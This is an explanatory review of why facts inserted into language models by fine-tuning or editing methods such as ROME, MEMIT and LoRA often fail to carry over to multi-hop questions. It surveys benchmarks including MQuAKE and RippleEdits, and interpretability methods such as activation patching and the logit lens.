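# Why facts inserted by fine-tuning or model editing fail to propagate to their consequences

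## What does it mean to insert a fact, and what should follow from it?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Much of the information in that text ends up in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed after training, so some facts become outdated when, for example, a government falls or a footballer changes clubs. Training a new model for every such change would cost too much, so researchers insert facts into the existing model instead. In fine-tuning, they train the model a little further on sentences that state the fact. In model editing, they compute a targeted change to some of the weights, meant to alter that fact and leave the rest alone. An inserted fact is one added to a trained model's weights by either method.

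Fine-tuning and model editing usually work in the narrow sense that the model gives the new fact when asked for it. But the model often answers questions that depend on the fact as if the fact had never been inserted. In those cases the fact has not propagated, meaning that the model's other answers have not changed in the ways that follow from it.

### One changed citizenship

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) illustrates the failure with an invented woman, Lena Hart, whose country of citizenship changes to Japan. Suppose the model previously answered Italy. Five questions then test the change.

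| Kind of question | Example | Right answer before | Right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which country is Lena Hart a citizen of? | Italy | Japan |
| Paraphrase | What nationality does Lena Hart hold? | Italian | Japanese |
| Two-hop | Who is the head of state of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of? | Sergio Mattarella | Naruhito |
| Reversed | Which of these four people is a citizen of Japan? | None of them | Lena Hart |
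| Unrelated | What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | Ottawa |

A fine-tuned model typically answers the direct question correctly, but answers the two-hop question with the old country's head of state or with someone who is not a head of state. The reversed question needs a list of names because Japan has more than a hundred million citizens. Studies of reversal tend to use relations with few right answers in either direction. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "B's mother is A" and "Who is A's son?"

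The unrelated question tests locality, the degree to which facts that should not change stay unchanged. It is needed because a model that answers "Japan" to everything would also pass the direct question. Canada's capital is an easy test. Lena Hart's birth year or another person's citizenship is a harder one, because it is more closely related to the inserted fact and more likely to be changed by mistake.

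Which answers should change depends partly on how one reads the relation. People can hold two passports, so if the new fact adds Japan without removing Italy, Mattarella is still a defensible answer. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish a modification, which replaces an object, as in Lena Hart's case, from an injection, which may add one to a set.

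### Triples, bridges and hops

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lena Hart, citizen of, Japan). *MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) writes an edit as a triple whose subject and relation stay the same while the object changes, which in this example gives (Lena Hart, citizen of, Italy → Japan). Triples form a chain when the object of one is the subject of the next. The two-hop question above uses the chain (Lena Hart, citizen of, Japan) and (Japan, head of state, Naruhito). Japan is the bridge entity, the middle term that the question describes but doesn't name.

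Here the inserted fact comes first in the chain, so this is a first-hop edit. The answer, Naruhito, does not appear in the training text about Lena Hart, so the model has to recall it from what it had already learned about Japan.

Suppose that Lena Hart wrote an invented novel, *Salt Road*, and that the model could already name its author. The question "Of which country is the author of *Salt Road* a citizen?" also takes two hops, but the inserted fact is the second. The bridge entity in this second-hop edit is Lena Hart, and the answer is "Japan", the word that the insertion made more likely. A model could answer correctly just by tending to produce "Japan" whenever something related to Lena Hart comes up. That tendency would not produce "Naruhito", so first-hop edits are the stricter test for fine-tuned models.

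One edit can be the first hop in one question and the second hop in another. Cohen and colleagues add a new sibling for the musician Prince, then ask for the profession of Prince's sibling, where the edit is the first hop, and for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, where it is the second. They call these tests Compositionality I and Compositionality II. A chain may also contain several edits. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the creator of WALL-E becomes James Watt and the University of Glasgow moves its headquarters to Beijing. Because Watt worked for the university, a fact that was not edited, the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator must change from Emeryville to Beijing.

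Models can fail in different ways when an edit changes the first hop of a two-hop question. After Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the claim that gelato comes from Portugal, the model completed "The capital of the country where gelato originated is" with "Rome", as if gelato still came from Italy. After training on the claim that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a Latvian citizen, it gave the official language of her country as "Latvia", which is the new object from the edit rather than the language of that country.

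### What happens between question and answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector. A stack of layers then revises these vectors; Qwen2.5-7B has 28. The vector at a position after a given layer is the hidden state there. Each layer has two parts, and both add their output to the vector. If h is the hidden state on arrival, then, with a rescaling step left out, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the update as

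h′ = h + Attn(h), followed by h_new = h′ + MLP(h′).

The first part, attention, moves information between positions. At the last word of "The country of citizenship of Lena Hart is", it can fetch what earlier layers have gathered at "Hart". It cannot fetch anything from later words. The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works at each position separately, and much of the research on factual recall places the lookup of facts there.

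*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes that lookup as MLP(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V. Each row of the matrix K is a key, and the layer measures how well the incoming vector x matches it. In the paper's model, the function f sets negative matches to zero. Each key has a corresponding value in V, and the layer outputs the sum of all values, weighted by how well their keys matched. If the hidden state at "Hart" matches a suitable key, the output can push that state towards Japan.

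Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, and human annotators found a recognisable pattern, such as text about television shows, for every key. The layers only partly resemble a lookup table, because a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 key-value pairs in a layer, so the output blends hundreds of entries.

A forward pass, the computation that produces one token, runs through the layers once and in order, which limits how a model can answer a two-hop question. In the prompt "The head of state of the country of citizenship of Lena Hart is", the description of the bridge entity, Japan, is complete at the token "Hart", so that is the earliest position whose hidden state could represent Japan. Some layer has to retrieve Japan there, and only later layers can use it to retrieve Naruhito. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak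 and Evans, 2024) explains that if the first fact is stored in the 20th layer and the second in the 10th, the pass has already gone through the 10th layer by the time the second fact is needed.

Writing out the intermediate step removes the constraint. The model generates each new token in a new pass from the bottom layer, with all earlier tokens as input. Once it has written "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan", the word "Japan" is part of that input, and the remaining question has one hop. Written steps like this are called a chain of thought. When the model must answer at once, it has to combine the facts inside the network, which is called latent reasoning.

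### How a fact gets into the weights

Fine-tuning continues the original training on a small text. For each token in "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan", the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the sum of −log p over the sentence. Gradient descent then changes the weights to lower this sum. The loss measures only how probable the sentence is, not whether the model gets related facts right, such as Hart's passport or the capital and emperor of Hart's country. Once the sentence is highly probable, the loss is close to zero and the weights barely change. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original matrix W and trains an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and an addition of rank 8, that means 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with almost 17 million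 in W. Shi's set-up is fairly typical. It trains one rank-8 LoRA per fact, spread over all attention and MLP matrices, with 40 passes over the sentence and six paraphrases. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found that full fine-tuning memorises facts in fewer passes than LoRA but does not consistently make the model better at using them.

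A locate-then-edit method applies the key-value picture almost literally, without training on sentences. Its designers first identify the MLP layers that matter most when the model recalls facts about a subject. To insert a new fact, the method records the vector that the name "Lena Hart" produces at the input to such a layer and uses it as the key. It then searches for an output vector that would make the model output "Japan", and uses that as the value. Finally, it changes the layer's weights so that this key yields this value while other keys yield nearly what they did before. ROME does this in one layer. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers to insert many facts at once, and AlphaEdit adds a constraint that protects existing knowledge. In all three, the new fact depends on a key that comes from the subject's name, which matters for questions like the one about *Salt Road* that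 never mention her.

### Looking inside a failed answer

Activation patching is a way to find which step led to a wrong answer. The experimenter replaces a hidden state with one from another run, layer or prompt and lets the computation continue. For Lena Hart, the experimenter would give the original model the sentence "This is about Japan" and save the hidden state at "Japan" after, say, layer 10. They would then give the fine-tuned model the prompt about her country's head of state, replace the state at "Hart" after layer 10 with the saved one, and let layers 11 to 28 run as usual. If the answer switches from Mattarella to Naruhito, the upper layers can still get from Japan to its head of state, but they lacked the right state at that position. The experiment needs a control because any disturbance might change the old answer. Patching in the state for an unrelated country at the same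 position should not produce Naruhito.

Dai and colleagues use a variant called self-patching, which copies the hidden states at the subject's name from one layer to another within the same model, on the same question, for example from layer 22 to layer 10. They try every pair of layers, or 784 pairs in a 28-layer model. With that many attempts, some will succeed by luck, so the best pair's score is an upper bound on what this copying can recover.

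The logit lens reads a model's hidden states without changing them. At the end of a normal pass, the model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same matrix to an earlier hidden state, W_U·h, to show which tokens score highest at that point. At "Hart" after layer 20, it might rank "Italy" above "Japan". Barez and colleagues warn against two inferences from such a list. If "Japan" is missing, the information may still be present, because middle layers may encode a country in a form that W_U cannot decode. Nor does a top rank for "Japan" prove that later layers use it. Patching can test directly whether they do, and it deserves more weight where the two methods disagree.

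### The same fact in the prompt

If someone states the new citizenship in the prompt instead of changing the weights, the same model often gets the consequences right. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each test question, and on LLaMA this beat ROME by 29 points on average. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) presents 75 hypothetical news items with 375 questions about their implications. Models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered well with the item in the prompt but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. Models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer struggled even with the item in the prompt, so weak reasoning is enough to explain their failures.

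Lampinen and colleagues found the starkest contrast between prompting and fine-tuning on descriptions of fictional celebrities. They asked a model, mostly Gemini 1.5 Flash, to pick the name that fitted a description after it had seen that name only before the description. With the whole data set in the prompt, accuracy was close to perfect. After fine-tuning on the same data, it was close to zero, well below chance for a choice among four names, because the model always preferred names it had been trained to produce. Prompting had a smaller advantage on comparisons between nonsense words, and almost none on categories about which the data contained a single fact.

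Chain-of-thought reasoning can't explain all of this, since Balesni and colleagues found that models combine two made-up facts from one prompt even when they must answer immediately. So the larger models can often make the inference, and they have the background knowledge it requires.

A fact in the prompt is available earlier in the forward pass than a fact in the weights. When "Japan" appears in the prompt, it is a token with its own hidden states from the bottom layer up, and attention can read them at any depth. When the fact is in the weights, the model has to produce a representation of Japan partway through the pass, early enough for later layers to use it in the next reasoning step.

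That leaves two broad explanations for why the model gives Lena Hart an Italian head of state. In a storage failure, the weights hold little more than a tendency to say "Japan" after certain words, which a further step cannot use. In a retrieval failure, the weights hold the new fact in a usable form, but the computation that needs it does not access it. Both produce the same wrong answer. If a self-patch restores the right answer, that is evidence for a retrieval failure, because the patch adds nothing that the network did not already contain.

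## How large is the gap between stating an inserted fact and using it?

Until 2023, researchers mostly tested whether an edited model repeated the new fact, in the same words or in a paraphrase, and whether unrelated facts had stayed the same. That year three groups also began to test the new fact's consequences. They used models that are small by current standards, but others have since found the same kind of gap in newer models.

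### Descriptions of new entities

Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, mainly used entities that appeared after the model was trained, such as storms and television series from 2020 and 2021. They fine-tuned the model on one sentence defining the entity and then had it fill a gap in a different sentence. For example, the definition of *Dracula* describes a horror drama series, and the model should then complete "Dracula makes me feel" with "scared" rather than options such as "athletic" and "brave". The definition doesn't mention fear, so the model must infer it from what it has already learned about horror.

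Entity Inferences is a set of 170 such multiple-choice sentences. A harder set, ECBD (Entity Cloze By Date), uses 1,000 sentences from the entities' Wikipedia articles and offers no answer options. Its metric is perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. ECBD-easy contains only sentences whose missing words also occur in the definition.

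The results below are for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. MEND is an editing method that uses a second network, trained beforehand, to turn the gradient from one example into a change to the model's weights.

| Test | Before | Full fine-tuning | MEND | Definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity Inferences, accuracy (higher is better) | 34.1% | 57.7% | 41.8% | 60.0% |
| ECBD, perplexity (lower is better) | 38.8 | 36.8 | 48.6 | 22.5 |
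| ECBD-easy, perplexity (lower is better) | 21.1 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 3.2 |

On Entity Inferences, fine-tuning scores almost as well as putting the definition in the prompt, but part of the gain may come from a general preference for certain words rather than knowledge about the new entity, because the fine-tuned model's accuracy on sentences about other, similar entities fell from 34 to 18 per cent. The definition also already contains the answer in 92 of the 170 sentences.

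On ECBD, where only 29 of the 1,000 answers occur in the definition, fine-tuning on the definition improved the score about an eighth as much as putting the definition in the prompt. On ECBD-easy, it improved the score half as much. More passes over the definition made the ECBD score worse. Putting a randomly chosen entity's definition in the prompt also made it worse, so the right definition helped because of its content. Onoe and colleagues concluded that the methods helped only where the definition and the tested sentence shared words.

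These tests measure the gap imperfectly because the model never has to state the definition. A poor score could also mean that it had barely learned the sentence.

### Chains of two to four facts

MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, avoids that problem by testing every fact in a chain separately. The researchers sampled chains of two to four facts from the database Wikidata and kept a chain only if GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall each of its facts. ChatGPT then wrote three versions of a question about each chain. To create the edits, the researchers replaced one or more objects with others that fit the same relation, then checked that the new chain led to a different answer and that GPT-J could recall its unedited facts. A wrong answer after a successful edit is therefore unlikely to come from missing background knowledge.

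They report three scores. Edit-wise success is the share of edits that the model recalls when asked directly. Instance-wise accuracy is the share of chains in which it recalls every single fact, edited or not. Multi-hop accuracy is the share of chains for which it answers at least one of the three question versions correctly. If f* is the edited model, C* the chain after the edit, Q the set of questions, a* the new answer and t(s, r) a direct question about subject s and relation r, a chain counts

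- towards instance-wise accuracy if f*(t(s, r)) = o for all (s, r, o) in C*;
- towards multi-hop accuracy if f*(q) = a* for some q in Q.

Multi-hop accuracy is thus lenient, since two of the three answers may be wrong. GPT-J still did badly on it, with each chain's edits inserted separately from all others:

| Method | Edits recalled (%) | All facts in the chain recalled (%) | Multi-hop (%) | Multi-hop with chain of thought (%) |
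|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

After editing with MEMIT, the model recalled every needed fact for 91.3 per cent of the chains but answered the question correctly for only 7.0 per cent. Vicuna-7B, the second model in the study, recalled 99.7 per cent of its edits after ROME but answered only 6.9 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly, down from 30.2 per cent before editing. The fine-tuning row is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because Zhong and colleagues trained a single layer and penalised large changes to its weights, and the model learned fewer than half of the edits.

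Chain of thought raised ROME's average score from 7.4 to 19.9 per cent, but the score was much higher on short chains than on long ones. With chain of thought, the model edited with ROME scored 37.3 per cent on two-hop questions, close to the unedited model's 39.5. It scored 10.0 against 31.1 on three-hop questions, and 7.7 against 52.4 on four-hop questions. Most of ROME's remaining loss was therefore on the longer chains, which often contain several edits. MEMIT lost more on two-hop questions, scoring 23.3 per cent. The unedited model scored highest on four-hop questions, possibly because many long chains end in a continent, a language or a well-known capital, which is easier to guess than a person's name.

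Invented edits might be harder for a model to absorb than real ones, so Zhong and colleagues also collected 1,868 chains in which one fact had changed between April 2021 and April 2023, such as who was British prime minister. ROME and MEMIT inserted all of these changes, yet after either method GPT-J answered only 0.3 per cent of the multi-hop questions correctly. Before editing it had scored 34.3 per cent, under a rule that also accepted outdated answers. MEND did far better on these edits, scoring 38.2 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 4.8 per cent for MEMIT. The changes involve only six relations, most of them positions such as head of state, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND edits those relations well.

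A practical update would involve many facts at once. Zhong and colleagues inserted the edits for 100, 1,000 and 3,000 chains together, with about two edits per chain. MEMIT's multi-hop accuracy with chain of thought fell from 11.8 per cent to 10.5, 7.9 and 5.4, and MEND's fell from 11.7 to 6.1. On the real changes, MEMIT's accuracy fell to zero when all 1,868 were inserted together, and MEND's fell to 4.6. Some of this decline may be forgetting, because a model that loses an edit also loses the answers that depend on it. These figures come from a version of the benchmark that Zhong and colleagues corrected in September 2024, after learning that some of its edits contradicted each other.

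### Six kinds of consequence

A chain is only one way an answer can depend on a fact. RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, distinguishes six criteria. The table applies them to an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

| Criterion | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Facts that follow from the meaning of the relation | Prince is a sibling of the new sibling |
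| Compositionality I | Chains in which the edit is the first hop | The profession of Prince's sibling |
| Compositionality II | Chains in which the edit is the second hop | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Subject aliasing | The same fact under another name | The siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson |
| Preservation | Other objects that the relation already had | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister |
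| Relation specificity | Other facts about the subject | Prince was still born in Minneapolis |

The first four criteria test propagation, and the last two test whether the edit damages something nearby.

Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, ran the benchmark on newer models, with one edit at a time, to get a baseline for their own method. They combined the two compositionality criteria into one score. These are their baseline results for MEMIT and for fine-tuning with LoRA, in per cent:

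| Model and method | Edit recalled | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I and II | Subject aliasing | Preservation | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 99.8 | 18.6 | 34.3 | 75.7 | 31.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 100.0 | 23.7 | 41.7 | 99.0 | 28.1 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MEMIT | 99.0 | 22.1 | 24.0 | 59.7 | 30.0 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 100.0 | 17.6 | 39.5 | 99.1 | 19.4 | 29.1 |

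Of the four propagation criteria, logical generalisation has the lowest score in every row. Dong and colleagues give the example of a model that learns of Donald Trump's return as US president but still names Jill Biden as first lady. Aliasing has the highest scores, which makes sense because the question still concerns the same person and its answer is still the inserted object.

The combined compositionality score hides a large difference between its two halves. *SUIT* (2025), which proposes an editing method of the same name, reports them separately for a test on 100 edits about popular entities. AlphaEdit scored 0.48 on Compositionality I but 0.00 on Compositionality II, where the edited fact is the second hop. The other two methods tested, SUIT and MEMIT, also scored 0.00 on Compositionality II. These exact zeros may partly reflect a small number of questions. But poor results on second-hop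 edits would be expected if the edit depends on a key made from Prince's name, because the question names only his record company.

Fine-tuned models show the opposite pattern. Shi found that they answered 81 to 89 per cent of MQuAKE's two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the second hop, but only about 30 per cent when it was the first. The type of consequence that fails most therefore depends on how the fact was inserted, although logical generalisation is weak under both approaches.

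Other RippleEdits scores vary so much between studies that their absolute values mean little. MEMIT scores 0.13 for aliasing in *SUIT* but 0.76 in Dong and colleagues' test on Llama-3-8B. Its preservation scores are 0.07 and 0.31 respectively, while AlphaEdit has a perfect 1.00. MEMIT's logical generalisation score, however, is 0.19 in both studies.

Question difficulty can't fully explain the low scores after editing, because putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best overall results in the original study by Cohen and colleagues.

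### Facts the model had never seen

When an edit changes a fact the model already knows, the new fact has to compete with the old one. Dai and colleagues largely avoided this by inserting facts that were new to the models. They took the facts from the biomedicine and academic publication parts of STaRK, a collection of knowledge bases. Before training, the six models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters, correctly answered at most 6 per cent of direct questions about these facts.

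Each test question depends on several facts that the model learns separately. For a chaining question, the model might learn that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then has to say which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. Both facts are new, which makes the task harder than a MQuAKE question with a single edit. For an intersection question, the model might learn that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries propiolactone, along with irrelevant facts such as a side effect of acitretin. It then has to name the protein that carries both.

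Dai and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts at once with LoRA. Accuracy on direct questions was at least 0.97 for every model in both fields. The accuracy on questions that combine the facts was as follows:

| Model | Biomedical chaining | Biomedical intersection | Academic chaining | Academic intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
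| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Intersection questions are easier because the model has often learned to give the correct answer in response to the names in the question. A model that answers "ALB" whenever it sees either drug's name can correctly say which protein carries both drugs without comparing anything. The same habit produces a wrong answer to the chaining question. The model responds to "embryo" with "IGFBP3", but the correct answer is "mecasermin", which it learned as the answer to a question about IGFBP3, and the chaining question never names IGFBP3. The high intersection scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can reason with new facts.

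Chain of thought helped with chaining, but most of the gap remained. On the biomedical questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.12 to 0.39 and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 0.08 to 0.13. On intersection questions, it lowered the 7B model's score from 0.77 to 0.40, perhaps partly because the scoring rejected every output that lacked the label "Answer:". Dai and colleagues recovered more of the chaining answers with self-patching.

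They describe the gap with two quantities. The accuracy gap is the difference at the end of training between accuracy on direct questions and accuracy on questions that require the facts to be used:

ΔA = A_mem − A_gen.

For Qwen2.5-7B on the biomedical questions, it is 0.87 for chaining and 0.22 for intersection. The time lag counts the extra training that the model needs before it can use what it has memorised:

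ΔT = T_gen − T_mem.

T_mem is the first epoch (pass over the training data) after which the model recalls the facts. T_gen is the first epoch from which it answers the combined question correctly ten times in a row.

Dai and colleagues measured the lag between memorising facts and using them by training a separate copy of the model for each question, for 30 epochs, on only the relevant facts. With LoRA, the four models memorised the facts for a chaining question after about 10 or 11 epochs. Those that learned to use the facts did so after 15 to 17 epochs, a lag of 4.6 to 6.1 epochs. Full fine-tuning shortened memorisation to two or three epochs and the lag to between 2.1 and 5.5.

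These lags cover only the more successful copies, because a copy has no T_gen unless it gives ten correct answers in a row. That excludes any copy that starts to succeed after epoch 21 of 30. With LoRA, only 30 to 33 per cent of the copies answered their chaining question correctly at the end. Full fine-tuning raised final accuracy to about 0.6 for the two Qwen models but left the two LLaMA models at about 0.3. On intersection questions, full fine-tuning produced the longest lags, 6 to 12 epochs, even though final accuracy was around 0.9.

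### Larger models and more facts

Model size makes little difference within the range these studies cover. On the biomedical chaining questions, accuracy rises from 0.08 to 0.12 between the smallest and largest Qwen models and from 0.10 to 0.18 between the smallest and largest LLaMA models. On the academic questions, it barely changes. Dong and colleagues found logical generalisation of between 16 and 24 per cent for every method, in models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. These studies don't cover the much larger models that companies now deploy, which may have stronger latent reasoning.

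The effect of the number of inserted facts is less clear. Dai and colleagues inserted between 10 and 10,000 facts into Qwen2.5-3B, and recall stayed at 0.98 or higher throughout, so forgetting cannot explain the failures there, though it might in MQuAKE. With 10 facts, the model correctly answered two of five chaining questions. With 100 or more, its accuracy stayed between 0.08 and 0.18. Five questions are too few to establish a trend, but the copies trained on the facts for a single question also suggest that accuracy is higher with fewer facts, since 32 per cent of them succeeded with the same model and LoRA. However, those runs used a lower learning rate and a more lenient rule for matching answers, so the comparison is imprecise. If inserting more facts does reduce accuracy, most of the drop seems to occur within the first hundred.

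The apparent size of the gap also depends on the standard of comparison. In Shi's tests from November 2026, fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled 97 to 100 per cent of the inserted facts, and the original models recalled 86 to 91 per cent of the second-hop facts. A model that could combine any two facts it recalled should answer more than 80 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly. After first-hop edits, the models answered about 30 per cent. But the original models answered only 51 to 54 per cent of the same questions using unedited facts, so more than half of the shortfall existed before the edits.

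## How well do models chain facts they learned in pretraining?

A model can fail a two-hop question about an inserted fact because the fact is new or because the question requires chaining two facts. To distinguish these causes, we need to know how often models correctly answer two-hop questions using facts from pretraining, the long first training on general text.

### How a model recalls one fact

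In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". For each model, they took about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly and disabled parts of the computation to see which parts the answer depended on. They describe recall as a three-step process.

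In the first, early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at its last token. At "Iron Man" in GPT-2's layer 40, the logit lens shows "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Near the top of the network, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens at that position also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers there cut this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 per cent.

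The relation, here "is owned by", then reaches the last position. Blocking that transfer lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that matches the relation from the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent. For 68 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's update to the last position. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention does more than copy here.

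*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP layers in recalling facts for GPT-style models but found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. Many experiments on inserted facts use Qwen models, so the exact location of a fact in GPT-J is a poor guide to its location in those models.

This account also suggests why the second hop can fail. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon. A representation of him emerges only partway through the model's layers, after some of the early layers that would normally add his attributes, including his wife.

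### Do models take both steps?

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) looked for evidence of each hop separately in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is".

To detect the first hop, they measured how strongly the hidden state x at the end of the description favours the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder. The measure is a logit lens with the usual rescaling step:

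EntRec(x) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x)·W_U), read at the first token of "Stevie Wonder".

They then checked whether this score is higher for "the singer of 'Superstition'" than for "the singer of 'Thriller'". At the best layer, it was higher in 71 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 78 per cent for the largest, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

For the second hop, they shifted the hidden state in the direction that raises the score fastest, x + α∇EntRec(x), and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 61 per cent for the largest, again against a chance level of 50. Both tests succeeded together in roughly 40 per cent of cases, against 25 by chance.

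These figures count how often a change goes in the expected direction. They don't measure how large the change is or whether the model answers correctly, and each is the peak over all layers, which somewhat overstates the result. Results also vary widely by question type. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 types passed a threshold of 64 per cent for both hops together. So some latent chaining occurs, but a larger model improved mainly at finding the bridge entity and hardly at all at using it.

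### Reaching the bridge entity too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied when each step happens in six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They dropped questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer", then compared questions the model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

The researchers read hidden states with Patchscopes, a form of activation patching. It inserts a hidden state into a different prompt, a list of names with short descriptions, and lets the model continue. If the model writes about John Lennon, the state encodes him. The researchers could decode the bridge entity (here, Lennon) at the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" in 41 to 78 per cent of cases. The final answer appeared several layers higher, at the last token of the full query. In LLaMA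 3 8B, which has 32 layers, when the model answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 and the answer around layer 14. When it answered incorrectly, the bridge entity appeared around layer 12.

That delay fits the idea that the model reaches the bridge entity too late, but it isn't equally clear in every model. In LLaMA 2 7B the difference was 0.2 layers, and in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the cases the model got wrong.

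The back-patching experiment tests the idea more directly. It resembles the self-patching of Dai and colleagues, but copies a hidden state only from a later layer to an earlier one, so that the lower layers process it again. A question counted as repaired if patching between any pair of layers produced the right answer.

| Model | Failures repaired by patching the end of the first-hop description | Failures repaired by patching the last token |
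|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

A 32-layer model has 496 possible layer pairs and an 80-layer one has 3,160, so some successes may be luck and these percentages are upper bounds, as with self-patching. But luck alone would not easily produce the pattern Biran and colleagues found at the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, where success was most common when a state from an upper layer went into a lower one.

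Even a genuine repair has more than one possible explanation. The upper layers may lack the second fact, or they may contain it but have too few layers left to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a third possibility. When the second hop differed from those in the two-hop training questions, the lower layers still represented the bridge entity correctly. The upper layers had also been trained on the relevant single facts, but they had mostly learned to turn such a representation into an output word, not to use it for the next hop.

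### Answers that appear before the bridge

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that models work through a chain layer by layer in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions with two to four hops, keeping only those for which the model answered both the full question and each individual fact correctly. If the model resolves the hops in order, the first bridge entity should become decodable at an earlier layer than the final answer. The table gives the average layer at which each first appeared in the unfiltered decoded text.

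| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama3-8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

By this comparison, the average order reverses only for Llama3-8B on four-hop questions. On three-hop questions, however, the answer came before the second bridge entity in both models. Reversals are more common in individual questions than in the averages. Where both entities were decodable in Llama3-8B, the answer came strictly first in 37 per cent of two-hop, 46 per cent of three-hop and 70 per cent of four-hop questions.

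Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many candidate entities at once. The words of the question can trigger recall of the answer at the last token before the model has worked out the bridge entity, and deeper attention layers then select among the candidates. Disturbing early layers in GPT-J harmed the answer more at the last tokens than at the subject, while the stronger Llama3-8B showed the reverse. They think back-patching helps because it strengthens the early recall of the answer.

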